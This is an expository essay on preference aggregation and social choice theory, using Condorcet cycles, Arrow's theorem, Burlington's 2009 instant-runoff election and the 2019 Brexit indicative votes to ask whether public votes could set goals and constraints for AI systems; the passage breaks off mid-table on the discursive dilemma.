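# Aggregating Human Preferences at the Scale of Societies, and Whether the Result Could Direct a Powerful AI

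## What preference aggregation is and how to tell whether it is faithful

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one collective decision. Elections do it with ballots, and AI companies do a version of it when they train a chatbot on the ratings of thousands of people. Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field began in eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival voting methods, and grew rapidly in the twentieth century with the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow and others.

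If AI systems come to make decisions that affect whole societies, somebody has to decide what those systems should aim for and what they may not do. One option is to let the public decide. That requires a procedure for turning millions of conflicting views into instructions without distorting them, and distortion can occur with as few as three voters.

### Three voters and three options

Suppose a three-member town board has one empty plot and three uses for it: a library (A), a park (B) and a clinic (C). The members rank them as follows.

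| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

The table is a *preference profile*, a list of every participant's ranking or rating of the options. An *aggregation rule* takes a preference profile and returns a collective choice or ranking. Condorcet's rule was to hold a majority vote on each pair of options. Voters 1 and 3 prefer the library (A) to the park (B), so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer the park to the clinic (C), so B beats C. Voters 2 and 3 prefer the clinic to the library, so C beats A.

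An option that beats every other option in such head-to-head votes is a *Condorcet winner*. The board has none, because a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each member has an orderly ranking, but the board as a whole does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the problem as one where anyone who starts from one option and keeps moving to the one that a majority prefers ends up back at the start. A cycle also gives whoever sets the order of the votes power over the outcome. With the same ballots, the clinic wins if the board first votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C. The library wins if the board starts with B against C, and the park wins if it starts with C against A.

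Borda's method uses more of each ranking. An option's *Borda score* is the share of voters who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. Two voters in three prefer the library to the park and one in three prefers it to the clinic, so its score is the average of 2/3 and 1/3, or 1/2. The park and the clinic also score 1/2, so Borda's rule produces a three-way tie. This describes the board's preferences fairly but doesn't determine what the board should build.

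On other profiles the rules return different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case with three options, X, Y and Z. X is the first choice of 34% of voters, who all rank Y second. The other 66% rank X last, and half of them rank Y first and half Z. If only first choices count, X wins. In head-to-head votes Y beats X by 66% to 34% and Z by 67% to 33%, so Y is the Condorcet winner, and it also has the highest Borda score. Someone therefore has to choose a rule before anyone can say what "the voters" want. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

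### Correct answers and conflicting wants

People aggregate opinions for two different purposes, and an argument that supports a procedure for one purpose may not support it for the other.

Some questions put to a group have a correct answer, such as whether a defendant committed the crime or whether a dam will hold. The Condorcet jury theorem is an optimistic result about such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

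If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of a group of three is right about 57% of the time, of 101 about 84%, and of 1,001 about 99.9%. With 1,001 voters, the expected number of correct votes is 551, and the typical deviation from that figure (the standard deviation) is only about 16. The majority is wrong only if the number of correct votes falls to 500 or fewer, which is more than three standard deviations below the expected number. By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 voters is almost always wrong.

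Independence is the weak premise. A secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't stop causes that affect all the voters at once, such as a lying witness they all heard or a newspaper they all read. For example, voters who are again right 55% of the time on average might all rely on the same evidence. In three cases out of four, the evidence is sound and each voter has a 60% chance of being right. In the fourth, it misleads and each has a 40% chance. A very large group is then almost certainly right when the evidence is sound and almost certainly wrong when it misleads, so its majority is right 75% of the time. Another ten million voters will not improve on that, because adding voters cancels out only private mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that, as such groups grow, their reliability approaches the probability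 that the facts before them point the right way, plus half the probability that the facts point neither way.

The board's quarrel over the plot is different because the members want different things, and none of them need be mistaken. Some philosophers hold that political questions of this kind also have correct answers, and if they do, the theorem would apply. But often the question is ambiguous. In a presidential election, the question may be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and voters seldom learn which.

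If we don't assume that a question has a correct answer, we need some other reason to choose a voting rule. One reason to choose majority rule is that it treats people equally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when voters change sides. It also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. But it is guaranteed to give the greatest total satisfaction only if everyone has the same amount at stake. For example, if 51 people mildly prefer a park and 49 urgently need a clinic, the park wins.

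Most questions about AI behaviour mix the two purposes. For example, deciding whether a chatbot should answer questions about drug doses depends partly on how often its answers lead to injury, which is a matter of fact. It also depends on how many injuries are acceptable in exchange for unrestricted access to the information. That is not, or at least not obviously, a factual question, and the jury theorem is no reason to give a large public vote special authority over it.

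### Counting views, and letting people learn first

Elections, opinion polls and user ratings count people's views as they stand. A second family of procedures first gives people information, time and a chance to argue with one another, then counts their views. The delay is useful because many people have never thought about the matter in question, and a poll counts their guesses alongside other people's convictions. However, the jury theorem assumes that people judge independently, and discussion weakens that independence. When members of a group share what they know, each has more information to judge by, but they all rely on the same information. The gain far outweighs the loss if the shared material is good. If whoever prepared it slanted it, discussion spreads the slant to the whole group.

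The larger difficulty is time. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (2015) calculated how long it would take for every citizen to speak on a single topic. At ten minutes each, a committee of ten needs an hour and forty minutes, while ten thousand citizens need about 1,667 hours, or more than two hundred eight-hour days. Meeting online would remove the need to travel, but people would still have to speak one at a time.

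Dahl warned against reading these figures too simply. In real town meetings a few people do most of the talking, and much of the discussion happens elsewhere. But he thought that probably well under a hundred people can speak in one meeting, and that these speakers in effect represent everyone who stays silent, with nothing to ensure that they resemble them. Elections do not solve the problem either. A member of the US Congress who gave ten minutes to each of the 400,000 adults in a district would need more than twenty years of eight-hour days.

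The Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Why Millions Can Deliberate* disputes that numbers are the real limit. It argues that modern societies organise time as if democracy belonged after working hours, and points to Athens, which ran a mass assembly open to all eligible citizens alongside its smaller bodies. The objection has some force, since Dahl's total assumes that people speak one after another. Ten thousand people in a thousand groups of ten could finish in under two hours, if someone funded the event. But each person would have heard only nine others, and the groups' conclusions would still need combining, which is the aggregation problem again. Athens is also a doubtful precedent because, by Dahl's account, its assembly could hold only a small fraction of the citizens, even after their number had fallen by perhaps half from its peak of around sixty thousand.

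The other option is to have a smaller, representative group talk. A *minipublic* is a group of ordinary people who are chosen by lottery (*sortition*) to resemble the population, and who study and discuss an issue. A hundred people speaking for ten minutes each need about two working days. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, puts the usual size at 15 to 100 participants. The database behind its *Innovative citizen participation* holds 733 deliberative processes from 1979 to 2023.

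Small assemblies have drawbacks. A community that makes up 2% of a country has roughly a 13% chance of having no members in a simple lottery of 100, which is one reason organisers commonly balance the draw by age, region, income and similar traits. Nearly everyone in the country is also outside the room, so they neither speak in the discussion nor learn from it.

### Goals and constraints

A public could give an AI system two kinds of instructions, goals and constraints. A *goal* is an outcome the system should bring about, and a *constraint* is a rule about what it may not do. For example, reducing a city's traffic deaths is a goal, while never deceiving the city's residents is a constraint that applies whatever the goal is.

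Constraints and goals place different demands on an aggregation rule. People can vote on a single constraint as a yes-or-no question, and a Condorcet cycle cannot arise with only two answers. A goal has to rank outcomes, usually many of them, and three are enough for a cycle. Suppose the town board told a machine to keep replacing whatever stands on the plot with whatever a majority prefers. With two votes out of three for each change, the machine would replace the library with the clinic, the clinic with the park, and the park with the library, and then repeat the sequence indefinitely.

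Constraints can conflict when they are combined. Voters may forbid higher taxes, cuts to services and borrowing, each by a comfortable majority, and leave a government with no permitted way to respond when costs rise. A list of constraints also doesn't determine which of the permitted actions the system should take, and in practice somebody else, most likely the developer, will decide.

### Five tests

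A procedure is faithful if the population could recognise its result as their own and that result governs what happens next. This definition is too vague to check directly, but it breaks down into five checkable tests.

*Representation* means that the participants resemble the population. A town meets this criterion if it draws a hundred residents by lottery and finds that they match the census and the town's range of opinion. If mostly retired homeowners attend a weekday afternoon hearing, the hearing isn't representative, however courteous and well informed they are.

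A procedure has *coherence* if its output is consistent and respects unanimity. Five flatmates who vote on how warm to keep the flat will normally pass this test. Each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite, so the middle favourite beats every other temperature. The three-member board fails because its majorities form a cycle. The test includes unanimity because a procedure can be consistent while ignoring the ballots. An official who fixes the ranking in advance will never produce a cycle, but may well choose the park when every voter preferred the library.

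*Resistance to manipulation* means that people cannot improve their result by misreporting their views, voting twice or controlling the agenda. A properly run secret majority vote between two options meets this standard, because voting for the option you like less can only help that option. Borda's rule can be manipulated, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Fifteen voters rank four options, and Z wins with a Borda score of 37/45 against 36/45 for X. One voter, whose true order is Y, X, Z, W, then submits X, Y, W, Z instead, moving X to the top and Z to the bottom. This swaps the two scores, so X wins, which she prefers to Z winning.

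The fourth test, *transfer*, is whether the wider public accepts the result. Suppose a minipublic spends several weekends on a plan for a congestion charge and comes to support it. The result transfers if the city then approves the charge in a referendum, but residents who saw none of the evidence may reject it. This test can conflict with the first, because the more the members learn, the less their opinions resemble those of the people they represent.

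*Effect* means that the result changes the decision. A council passes this test if it drops its own bus plan for the one a citizens' panel recommended. But if it publishes the panel's report and then builds what it had always intended to build, it fails, even if the two plans coincide, because the panel made no difference. An AI company also fails if it surveys the public about its model's rules and then trains the model on a text it had already settled.

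## Burlington's mayoral election of 2009 and what voting theory proves

In March 2009, Burlington, Vermont, held a mayoral election in which each of three candidates had a good claim to have won. The city used *instant runoff voting*, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. Voters rank as many candidates as they like. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the one with the fewest and transfer each of those ballots to the voter's next remaining choice. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate.

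The incumbent, Bob Kiss of the Vermont Progressive Party, faced two main rivals, Republican Kurt Wright and Democrat Andy Montroll. Wright led with 2,951 first-choice votes, followed by Kiss with 2,585 and Montroll with 2,063. An independent and a Green were then eliminated, and their ballots went to the remaining candidates. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) lists the ballots after these transfers, with figures that differ from the official ones by a few votes.

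| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll now had the fewest first choices, so officials eliminated him. Of his ballots, 1,332 went to Kiss and 767 to Wright, and 455 left the count because they ranked neither. Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064.

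The table also shows how each pair of candidates would have fared head to head. Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477, because 1,513 of Wright's supporters preferred him to Kiss, adding to his own 2,554. He would have beaten Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Montroll was therefore the Condorcet winner, but he was eliminated before both Kiss and Wright.

| Rule | Deciding figures | Winner |
|---|---|---|
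| Plurality (most first choices) | Wright 2,951, Kiss 2,585, Montroll 2,063 | Wright |
| Separate runoff between the top two | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Kiss |
| Instant runoff | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | Kiss |
| Borda (votes added over both pairings) | Montroll 8,664, Kiss 7,791, Wright 7,732 | Montroll |
| Condorcet | Montroll wins both pairings | Montroll |

Montroll's claim to the office is debatable. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, point out that in a three-way race instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first choices, and they doubt that voters would often tolerate such a mayor. Voting theorists call this pattern a *centre squeeze*, in which rivals on either side take first choices from a candidate whom most voters find acceptable. Another occurred in Alaska's special election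 for the US House in August 2022. The Republican Nick Begich had the fewest first choices of the three main candidates, although he would have beaten both the Democratic winner, Mary Peltola, and his fellow Republican Sarah Palin head to head.

### Losing by gaining votes

A voting rule is *monotonic* if moving the winner up some ballots, and changing nothing else, can never make that candidate lose. Instant runoff is not monotonic, as McCune and McCune show with Burlington's ballots. Kiss won, but he would have lost if 750 of Wright's voters had moved him to the top of their ballots. Of these voters, 300 had ranked Kiss second and 450 had ranked only Wright.

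Suppose they had all ranked Kiss first. He would have had 3,732 first choices, Montroll 2,554 and Wright 2,547. Officials would then have eliminated Wright, by seven votes, instead of Montroll. Wright's remaining ballots rank Montroll above Kiss by 1,513 to 195, so Montroll would have won the final count by 4,067 to 3,927. Kiss won the real election because he faced Wright in the final count. With the extra supporters, he would have faced Montroll, a stronger opponent.

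In March 2010 the city's voters repealed instant runoff by 3,972 votes to 3,669. It is hard to say how much the oddities of the count contributed. Kiss was by then unpopular because of the troubles of the city's telecoms company, though the repeal campaigners said they objected to the method itself. The rule that voters restored required a separate runoff whenever no candidate passed 40%, and it would also have elected Kiss on the 2009 ballots. Voters later brought back ranked ballots, approving them for council elections in 2021 by 64% to 36% and for mayoral elections in 2023. In the first mayoral race under the revived system, in March 2024, Emma Mulvaney-Stanak won in the first round with 51.4% of first choices.

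### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1950 and 1951, shows why Burlington could not have adopted a voting rule whose results nobody could reasonably fault. It concerns rules that combine all voters' rankings into one collective ranking, and it sets four conditions.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a collective ranking for every possible preference profile. The ranking has to be orderly, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
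- *Unanimity*: if every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B. Where voters place C makes no difference.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single voter whose every preference becomes the collective one regardless of what the others want.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all four. Majority voting on pairs of options meets the last three, as *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) notes, but fails unrestricted domain because some profiles produce a cycle. Instant runoff violates independence. If Wright's supporters in Burlington had all moved him to the bottom of their ballots, Montroll would have beaten Kiss, even though every voter would still have ranked Montroll and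 Kiss in the same order.

The theorem has a short proof. A group of voters is *decisive* if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the collective ranking places that option higher, whatever other voters prefer. By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. If we keep shrinking the group, we end with one decisive voter, who is a dictator.

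The preliminary step is to show that a group is decisive over every pair of options if, in some profile, all its members prefer A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the collective ranking puts A above B. Suppose there is a third option, C. Let the members rank A above B and B above C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C, ordering A and C however they like. The collective ranking still puts A above B, by independence, because no voter has changed their order of those two. It puts B above C by unanimity, so it puts A above C. Only the group's members had to prefer A to C, and by independence the position of B cannot have affected the result, so the group can impose A over C on everybody. A mirror-image argument, with C placed above A on every ballot, shows that the group can also impose C over B, and repeating these two moves covers all the pairs.

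Now take any decisive group with at least two members, divide it in two, and give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part of the decisive group (the ABC voters) | A, B, C |
| The rest of the decisive group (the BCA voters) | B, C, A |
| Everyone outside the group | C, A, B |

This is the town board's cycle again, with blocs of voters in place of the three members. The whole decisive group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If A is also above C, the ABC voters have prevailed over everyone else, since all the others prefer C to A. By the preliminary step, the ABC voters are then decisive. If A is not above C, it must be below B. Only the BCA voters prefer B to A, so they are decisive. In both cases a smaller group has the power the larger one had, which completes the proof.

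### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow did not ask whether voters would fill in their ballots honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about this for rules that pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, then either one voter dictates the winner or, for some combination of voters' preferences, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

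Burlington's figures can be adapted to show how a voter can gain by misreporting her preferences. In the actual election, 1,513 people ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss third, and got Kiss. If 371 of them had put Montroll first instead, Kiss would have had 2,982 first choices, Wright 2,926 and Montroll 2,925. Montroll would still have been eliminated, and Kiss would still have won. But if one more of these voters had also swapped Wright and Montroll, Montroll would have led Wright by one vote. Wright would have been eliminated, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477. That last voter, who preferred Wright, would have got her second choice instead of her third.

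She would need to know the exact vote totals or belong to a bloc of several hundred people acting together. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, searched 182 American elections in which nobody had a first-round majority. Only 3.8% of them had a set of voters who could have elected someone they preferred to the winner by moving that candidate to first place. Even then, the tactic might have failed if too many voters had used it. In a 2008 county race in Washington state, about 15,000 supporters of one candidate could have elected their second choice with false rankings, but if more than 26,482 had tried it, they would have eliminated their own favourite and still lost.

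Alaska gives the best evidence on what voters do when they have the information. The August 2022 election was in effect repeated that November with the same three main candidates. Palin's supporters had just seen that she could not beat Peltola and that Begich might. Yet Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that instant runoff is manipulable in theory but hardly at all in practice. That seems right for large public elections, though a committee of nine who know one another's views is a different case.

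### Ways out and their prices

If any one of Arrow's conditions is dropped, the rest can all be satisfied together. Three ways around Arrow's theorem have attracted serious support, counting one that uses chance and is mainly meant to address manipulation.

The economist Duncan Black worked out the best-known escape in 1948, which gives up unrestricted domain. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and every voter likes them less and less on either side of a favourite, as with the flatmates choosing a temperature. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter prefers her favourite to any option on its right, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further left. Together they are a majority. The same holds for options to the left. A rule that chooses the median favourite also gives voters no reason to lie, because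 a voter who misstates her favourite can only leave the median where it is or push it further from what she wants.

Burlington came close to this pattern. If Kiss stands on the left, Montroll in the middle and Wright on the right, a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks Montroll last. Of the 6,521 people who ranked at least two of the three, 866 (13%) ranked him last. If we line up all 8,833 ballots from left to right, the median ballot is one of Montroll's, and he was the Condorcet winner. He still lost, because instant runoff can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when single-peaked preferences guarantee that one exists. However, McCune and Wilson show that when voters' rankings are complete and single-peaked, instant runoff cannot elect the candidate with the most last-place rankings.

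This escape depends on voters' preferences, which nobody can legislate (the deliberative polls discussed later address whether discussion can bring voters onto a common line). It also tends to fail when options differ in more than one respect. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote. If the proposal is $50, $50 and nothing, the person left out can offer one of the others $60 and keep $40, which passes by two votes to one. The person now left out can do the same, and so on without end, because in every division two people could get more by joining against the third.

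Another escape is to draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. No voter could gain by lying, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins. Gibbard showed in 1977 that with three or more options, lotteries of this kind are the only rules that are immune to manipulation and never select an option when everyone prefers some other one. Among Burlington's last three candidates, Wright would have had a 37% chance, Kiss 34% and Montroll 29%. This is fair over many elections, but in any single one a candidate with 2% support has a one-in-fifty chance of becoming mayor. Other lotteries, including the maximal lotteries discussed later in connection with AI training, also use the head-to-head results.

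The remaining escape is to weaken independence, and its leading recent defender is the economist Eric Maskin. Maskin (2025) argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that Arrow's condition is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He agrees in his 2024 manuscript that the condition is useful because it rules out spoilers, candidates who split the support of a similar rival and so hand the election to someone else, but he thinks a weaker condition can rule them out too. Under the weaker condition, which Gendler (2024) describes in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, the collective order of A and B may depend both on how each voter orders them and on how many other candidates the voter puts between them. A voter who ranks Kiss first and Wright fifth gives some sign of caring more about the difference than one who ranks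 them first and second. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only one that meets this condition together with several axioms that almost all familiar rules satisfy.

Maskin's proof treats the electorate as a continuum of infinitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended it to finite electorates by adding an axiom that small changes in preferences should not change the result too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) contains another finite version, for four or more candidates. For exactly three, however, Gendler constructed rules that satisfy the modified condition and other sensible requirements but are still far from Borda's, so the result depends heavily on the supporting axioms.

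The gap between two candidates on a ballot is also an unreliable measure of how strongly a voter feels, because it depends partly on who else is running, and a party can widen it by nominating more people. (A later section covers ballots that measure intensity directly.) Borda's rule can be manipulated, as the fifteen-voter example in the previous section showed, and it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) tested five versions of the rule, which differ in how they score incomplete ballots, and found that these failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 2.6% to 5.5% of the American elections studied.

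Weakening independence does not have to lead to Borda's rule either. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, relax the condition differently and derive a rule that keeps the head-to-head results but sets aside the narrowest majority in each cycle. Maskin himself considers more than one reform. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, argue that electing the Condorcet winner is better than plurality, runoffs or instant runoff, partly because it tends to favour compromise. The choice between Borda's rule and Condorcet's would not have mattered in Burlington, since both choose Montroll.

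### How often elections go wrong

Both theorems show that for every rule, at least one profile causes trouble, but they don't show how common such profiles are. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. If the voters in a large electorate each chose a ranking at random, about 9% of three-candidate elections would have no Condorcet winner. Real voters don't choose at random, so the actual frequency has to be estimated from data.

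The largest recent counts put the share of political elections without a Condorcet winner below 1%. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found no Condorcet winner in two of 538 ranked-ballot elections from the United States (the 538 include 28 for officers of the American Psychological Association), 14 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and none of 328 Australian elections, or 16 of 1,936 in total. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people had rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and found one cycle, in Peru's presidential election of 2011, which disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. To check whether the results depended on who happened to answer the surveys, they redrew each sample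 10,000 times. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle.

But cycles do exist. In the 2021 race for a Minneapolis council seat, McCune and McCune found that Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah, who took the seat, beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. The other American case is a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where one of the three head-to-head contests was decided by only 46 votes.

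Contests without a Condorcet winner are much more common outside politics. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free internet voting service. The polls that had one averaged just 33 ballots and nine options, and small numbers of ballots make ties and near-ties more likely. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites Andrew Myers, who runs the service, as reporting a Condorcet winner in 83% of its polls with at least 10 votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300. Poll size may not fully explain the difference from politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a Condorcet winner in 86% of a mixed collection that includes sports results, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that voters' views of parties and presidential candidates mostly follow a few lines of political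 conflict, perhaps only one, while rankings of cities have no obvious counterpart to left and right.

Burlington had a Condorcet winner, but instant runoff did not elect him. Such failures are also uncommon. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 real ranked-ballot elections, found that instant runoff and Condorcet rules agree in the overwhelming majority of cases. Among the 181 elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's collection that had a Condorcet winner, instant runoff failed to elect that candidate in two, Burlington's and Alaska's. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found a higher failure rate of 4.5%, or 52 of 1,158 elections, however many candidates voters could rank. Nearly all the elections in that collection filled several seats, so applying a single-winner rule to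 them is somewhat artificial.

A much more common shortcoming, which gets less attention from theorists, is that the winner finishes with less than half of all votes cast because many ballots rank neither finalist. Graham-Squire and McCune found this in 95 of their 182 elections, including Burlington's, where Kiss won with 48%.

### Riker and Mackie

In his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, the political scientist William Riker argued from the theorems that an election result cannot be read as the will of the people, and that the phrase has no clear meaning. Different reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same ballots. Strategic voting and control of the agenda can distort the result further, and an observer who sees only the outcome usually cannot tell if they have. Riker still valued elections because they let citizens vote officials out.

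In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined the historical episodes that Riker and others had offered as examples of cycles, including Riker's account of American politics before the Civil War. He argued that almost all of these examples rested on mistaken reconstructions of what people had preferred. He also held that voters' preferences are usually similar enough that any sensible rule would produce much the same result.

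For elections between candidates, the evidence since then favours Mackie. Riker could have used Burlington as an example, since three familiar voting rules elect three different candidates. But the ballots clearly show that 54% of the voters who expressed a preference between Montroll and Kiss preferred Montroll, and that Wright would have lost to either of them. They leave open whether a broadly acceptable candidate should beat one with more devoted supporters. That is a disagreement about what an election is for, and a city can settle it when it picks a rule. The case also counts against Riker's fallback position, that elections let voters remove officials. A majority wanted to replace Kiss, the incumbent, with Montroll but failed, so the power to remove officials depends on the choice of rule as much as the popular will does.

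Mackie's position is weaker when people vote on policies that differ in several respects. Barbaro and Kurella note that a Condorcet winner then exists only if preferences are arranged symmetrically around some point, which is very unlikely in a large electorate. They also note that a cycle among three options can spread to the whole set. Their survey data cannot test this, because parties and candidates have already combined the policies into a few bundles. Whoever chooses the bundles may hide a cycle by leaving one of the options in it off the ballot, and counting the ballots would not reveal it.

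## The Brexit votes of 2019 and majorities that contradict one another

In June 2016, 52% of voters in a British referendum chose to leave the European Union. The ballot offered only "leave" and "remain", so no cycle was possible, but "leave" covered arrangements as different as keeping most of the EU's trade rules and departing with no agreement. Parliament had to choose among them. The House of Commons rejected Prime Minister Theresa May's withdrawal agreement by 230 votes in January 2019 and by 149 in March. As the Institute for Government's *Indicative votes on Brexit* recounts, MPs then voted by 329 to 302 to take control of the Commons timetable, and used the time for *indicative votes*, which are non-binding votes on a range of options.

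On 27 March MPs voted yes or no on each of eight options and rejected them all. On 1 April they rejected four more, some revised versions of the earlier ones. The tallies for the closest motions come from UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* and *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019).

| Motion | 27 March (for–against) | 1 April (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union with the EU | 264–272 | 273–276 |
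| Referendum on any deal | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Common Market 2.0 (single market plus a customs arrangement) | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Labour's own plan | 237–307 | no vote |

MPs also voted by 400 to 160 against leaving without a deal and by 293 to 184 against cancelling Brexit to avoid that outcome. On 29 March, between the two rounds, they rejected May's agreement for the third time, by 58 votes. The Commons now had majorities against leaving on the only terms the EU had agreed to, against leaving without a deal, and against staying. An MP who still hoped for a different deal could cast all three votes without contradiction, but no such deal had a majority either. On 3 April MPs refused to hold a third round. The UK left in January 2020, after an election gave a new prime minister, Boris Johnson, a large majority.

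### Why every option failed

Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian (2019), in *Breaking the Brexit Impasse*, warned of this result before the votes took place. In a yes-or-no vote on one option, each voter may have a different idea of what will happen if it fails. In their example, three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, BAC and CAB. A beats each rival by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. But in a yes-or-no vote on A, the voters who prefer B and C may both vote no, each hoping to get their favourite next. B and C can fail too, and it then looks as if no option has a majority. Something similar happened in 2003, when the Commons voted on seven options for reforming the House of Lords and rejected them all.

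The political theorists List and Spiekermann tried to arrange MPs along a line so that the supporters of each option stood next to one another. They could place 511 of the 602 MPs who cast at least one vote on 27 March, and 550 of 604 on 1 April. In both rounds the MPs in the middle supported both the customs union and Common Market 2.0. Black's result about single-peaked preferences shows that a middle position is an advantage in head-to-head votes, but it can be a handicap in yes-or-no votes because people at both ends may vote no for opposite reasons. *60% of MPs voted for alternatives to PM's deal last night* (Dixon 2019) reports that 367 of the 610 MPs who voted on 1 April backed at least one of the top three motions, yet none of the three passed.

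Klemperer, a researcher at the Constitution Society, argues that strategic voting was a central reason for the failure. MPs were supposed to approve every option they could accept, but many supported only their favourite and opposed or abstained on the compromises. Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat, said that she had voted only for her ideal outcomes because she could not rank the options. According to the party figures in The New World's *Indicative Votes 2*, five Liberal Democrats and the Green MP, Caroline Lucas, voted against the customs union on 1 April. If these six had abstained, it would have passed by 273 to 270. No Scottish National Party MP voted on it, although 32 of them supported Common Market 2.0, and the votes of four of those 32 could have carried the customs union. Still, the voting record doesn't show why MPs voted as they did, and some of these MPs may simply have thought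 a customs union was a bad idea.

Party discipline further complicates the figures. LabourList's *Brexit indicative votes* (2019) reports that Labour ordered its MPs to support the customs union on 27 March but only encouraged them to support Common Market 2.0. LabourList's *MPs reject all options again in latest Brexit indicative votes* (2019) reports that Labour ordered them to support both in the second round. Common Market 2.0 gained 73 votes in that round, some of them probably because of the order rather than a change of mind. According to the campaign site BrexitCentral's *Results of the Brexit indicative votes II*, Conservative MPs had a free vote, except for cabinet ministers, whom the party told to abstain. The tallies therefore include some reluctant supporters and omit the views of most of the government.

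The customs union lost by three votes, so any of these causes could account for its defeat. The voting method best explains why all twelve motions failed, because it let each group reject its second choice without saying what it would accept instead. A ranked ballot would have produced a winner, but Klemperer notes that instant runoff might have eliminated the compromise options early, as it eliminated Montroll in Burlington.

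There may also have been no option that a majority of MPs preferred to each of the others. C. J. Tyson, writing for VoxEU, used MPs' votes to infer how they would rank remaining, leaving with a deal and leaving without one. The deal easily beat no deal. The other two comparisons depended on guesses about MPs who had stayed loyal to their party leaders, and some of those guesses produced a cycle, with majorities for a deal over no deal, no deal over remaining, and remaining over a deal. In that case, procedure would have decided the outcome, and no deal would have had an advantage because it was the legal default if MPs agreed on nothing.

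### The discursive dilemma

Majorities can also contradict one another when people vote on a general rule and on how it applies. Suppose the public votes on three statements about an AI model and divides into three equal groups.

| | "Answer every lawful question" | "This question is lawful" | "Answer it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
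| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

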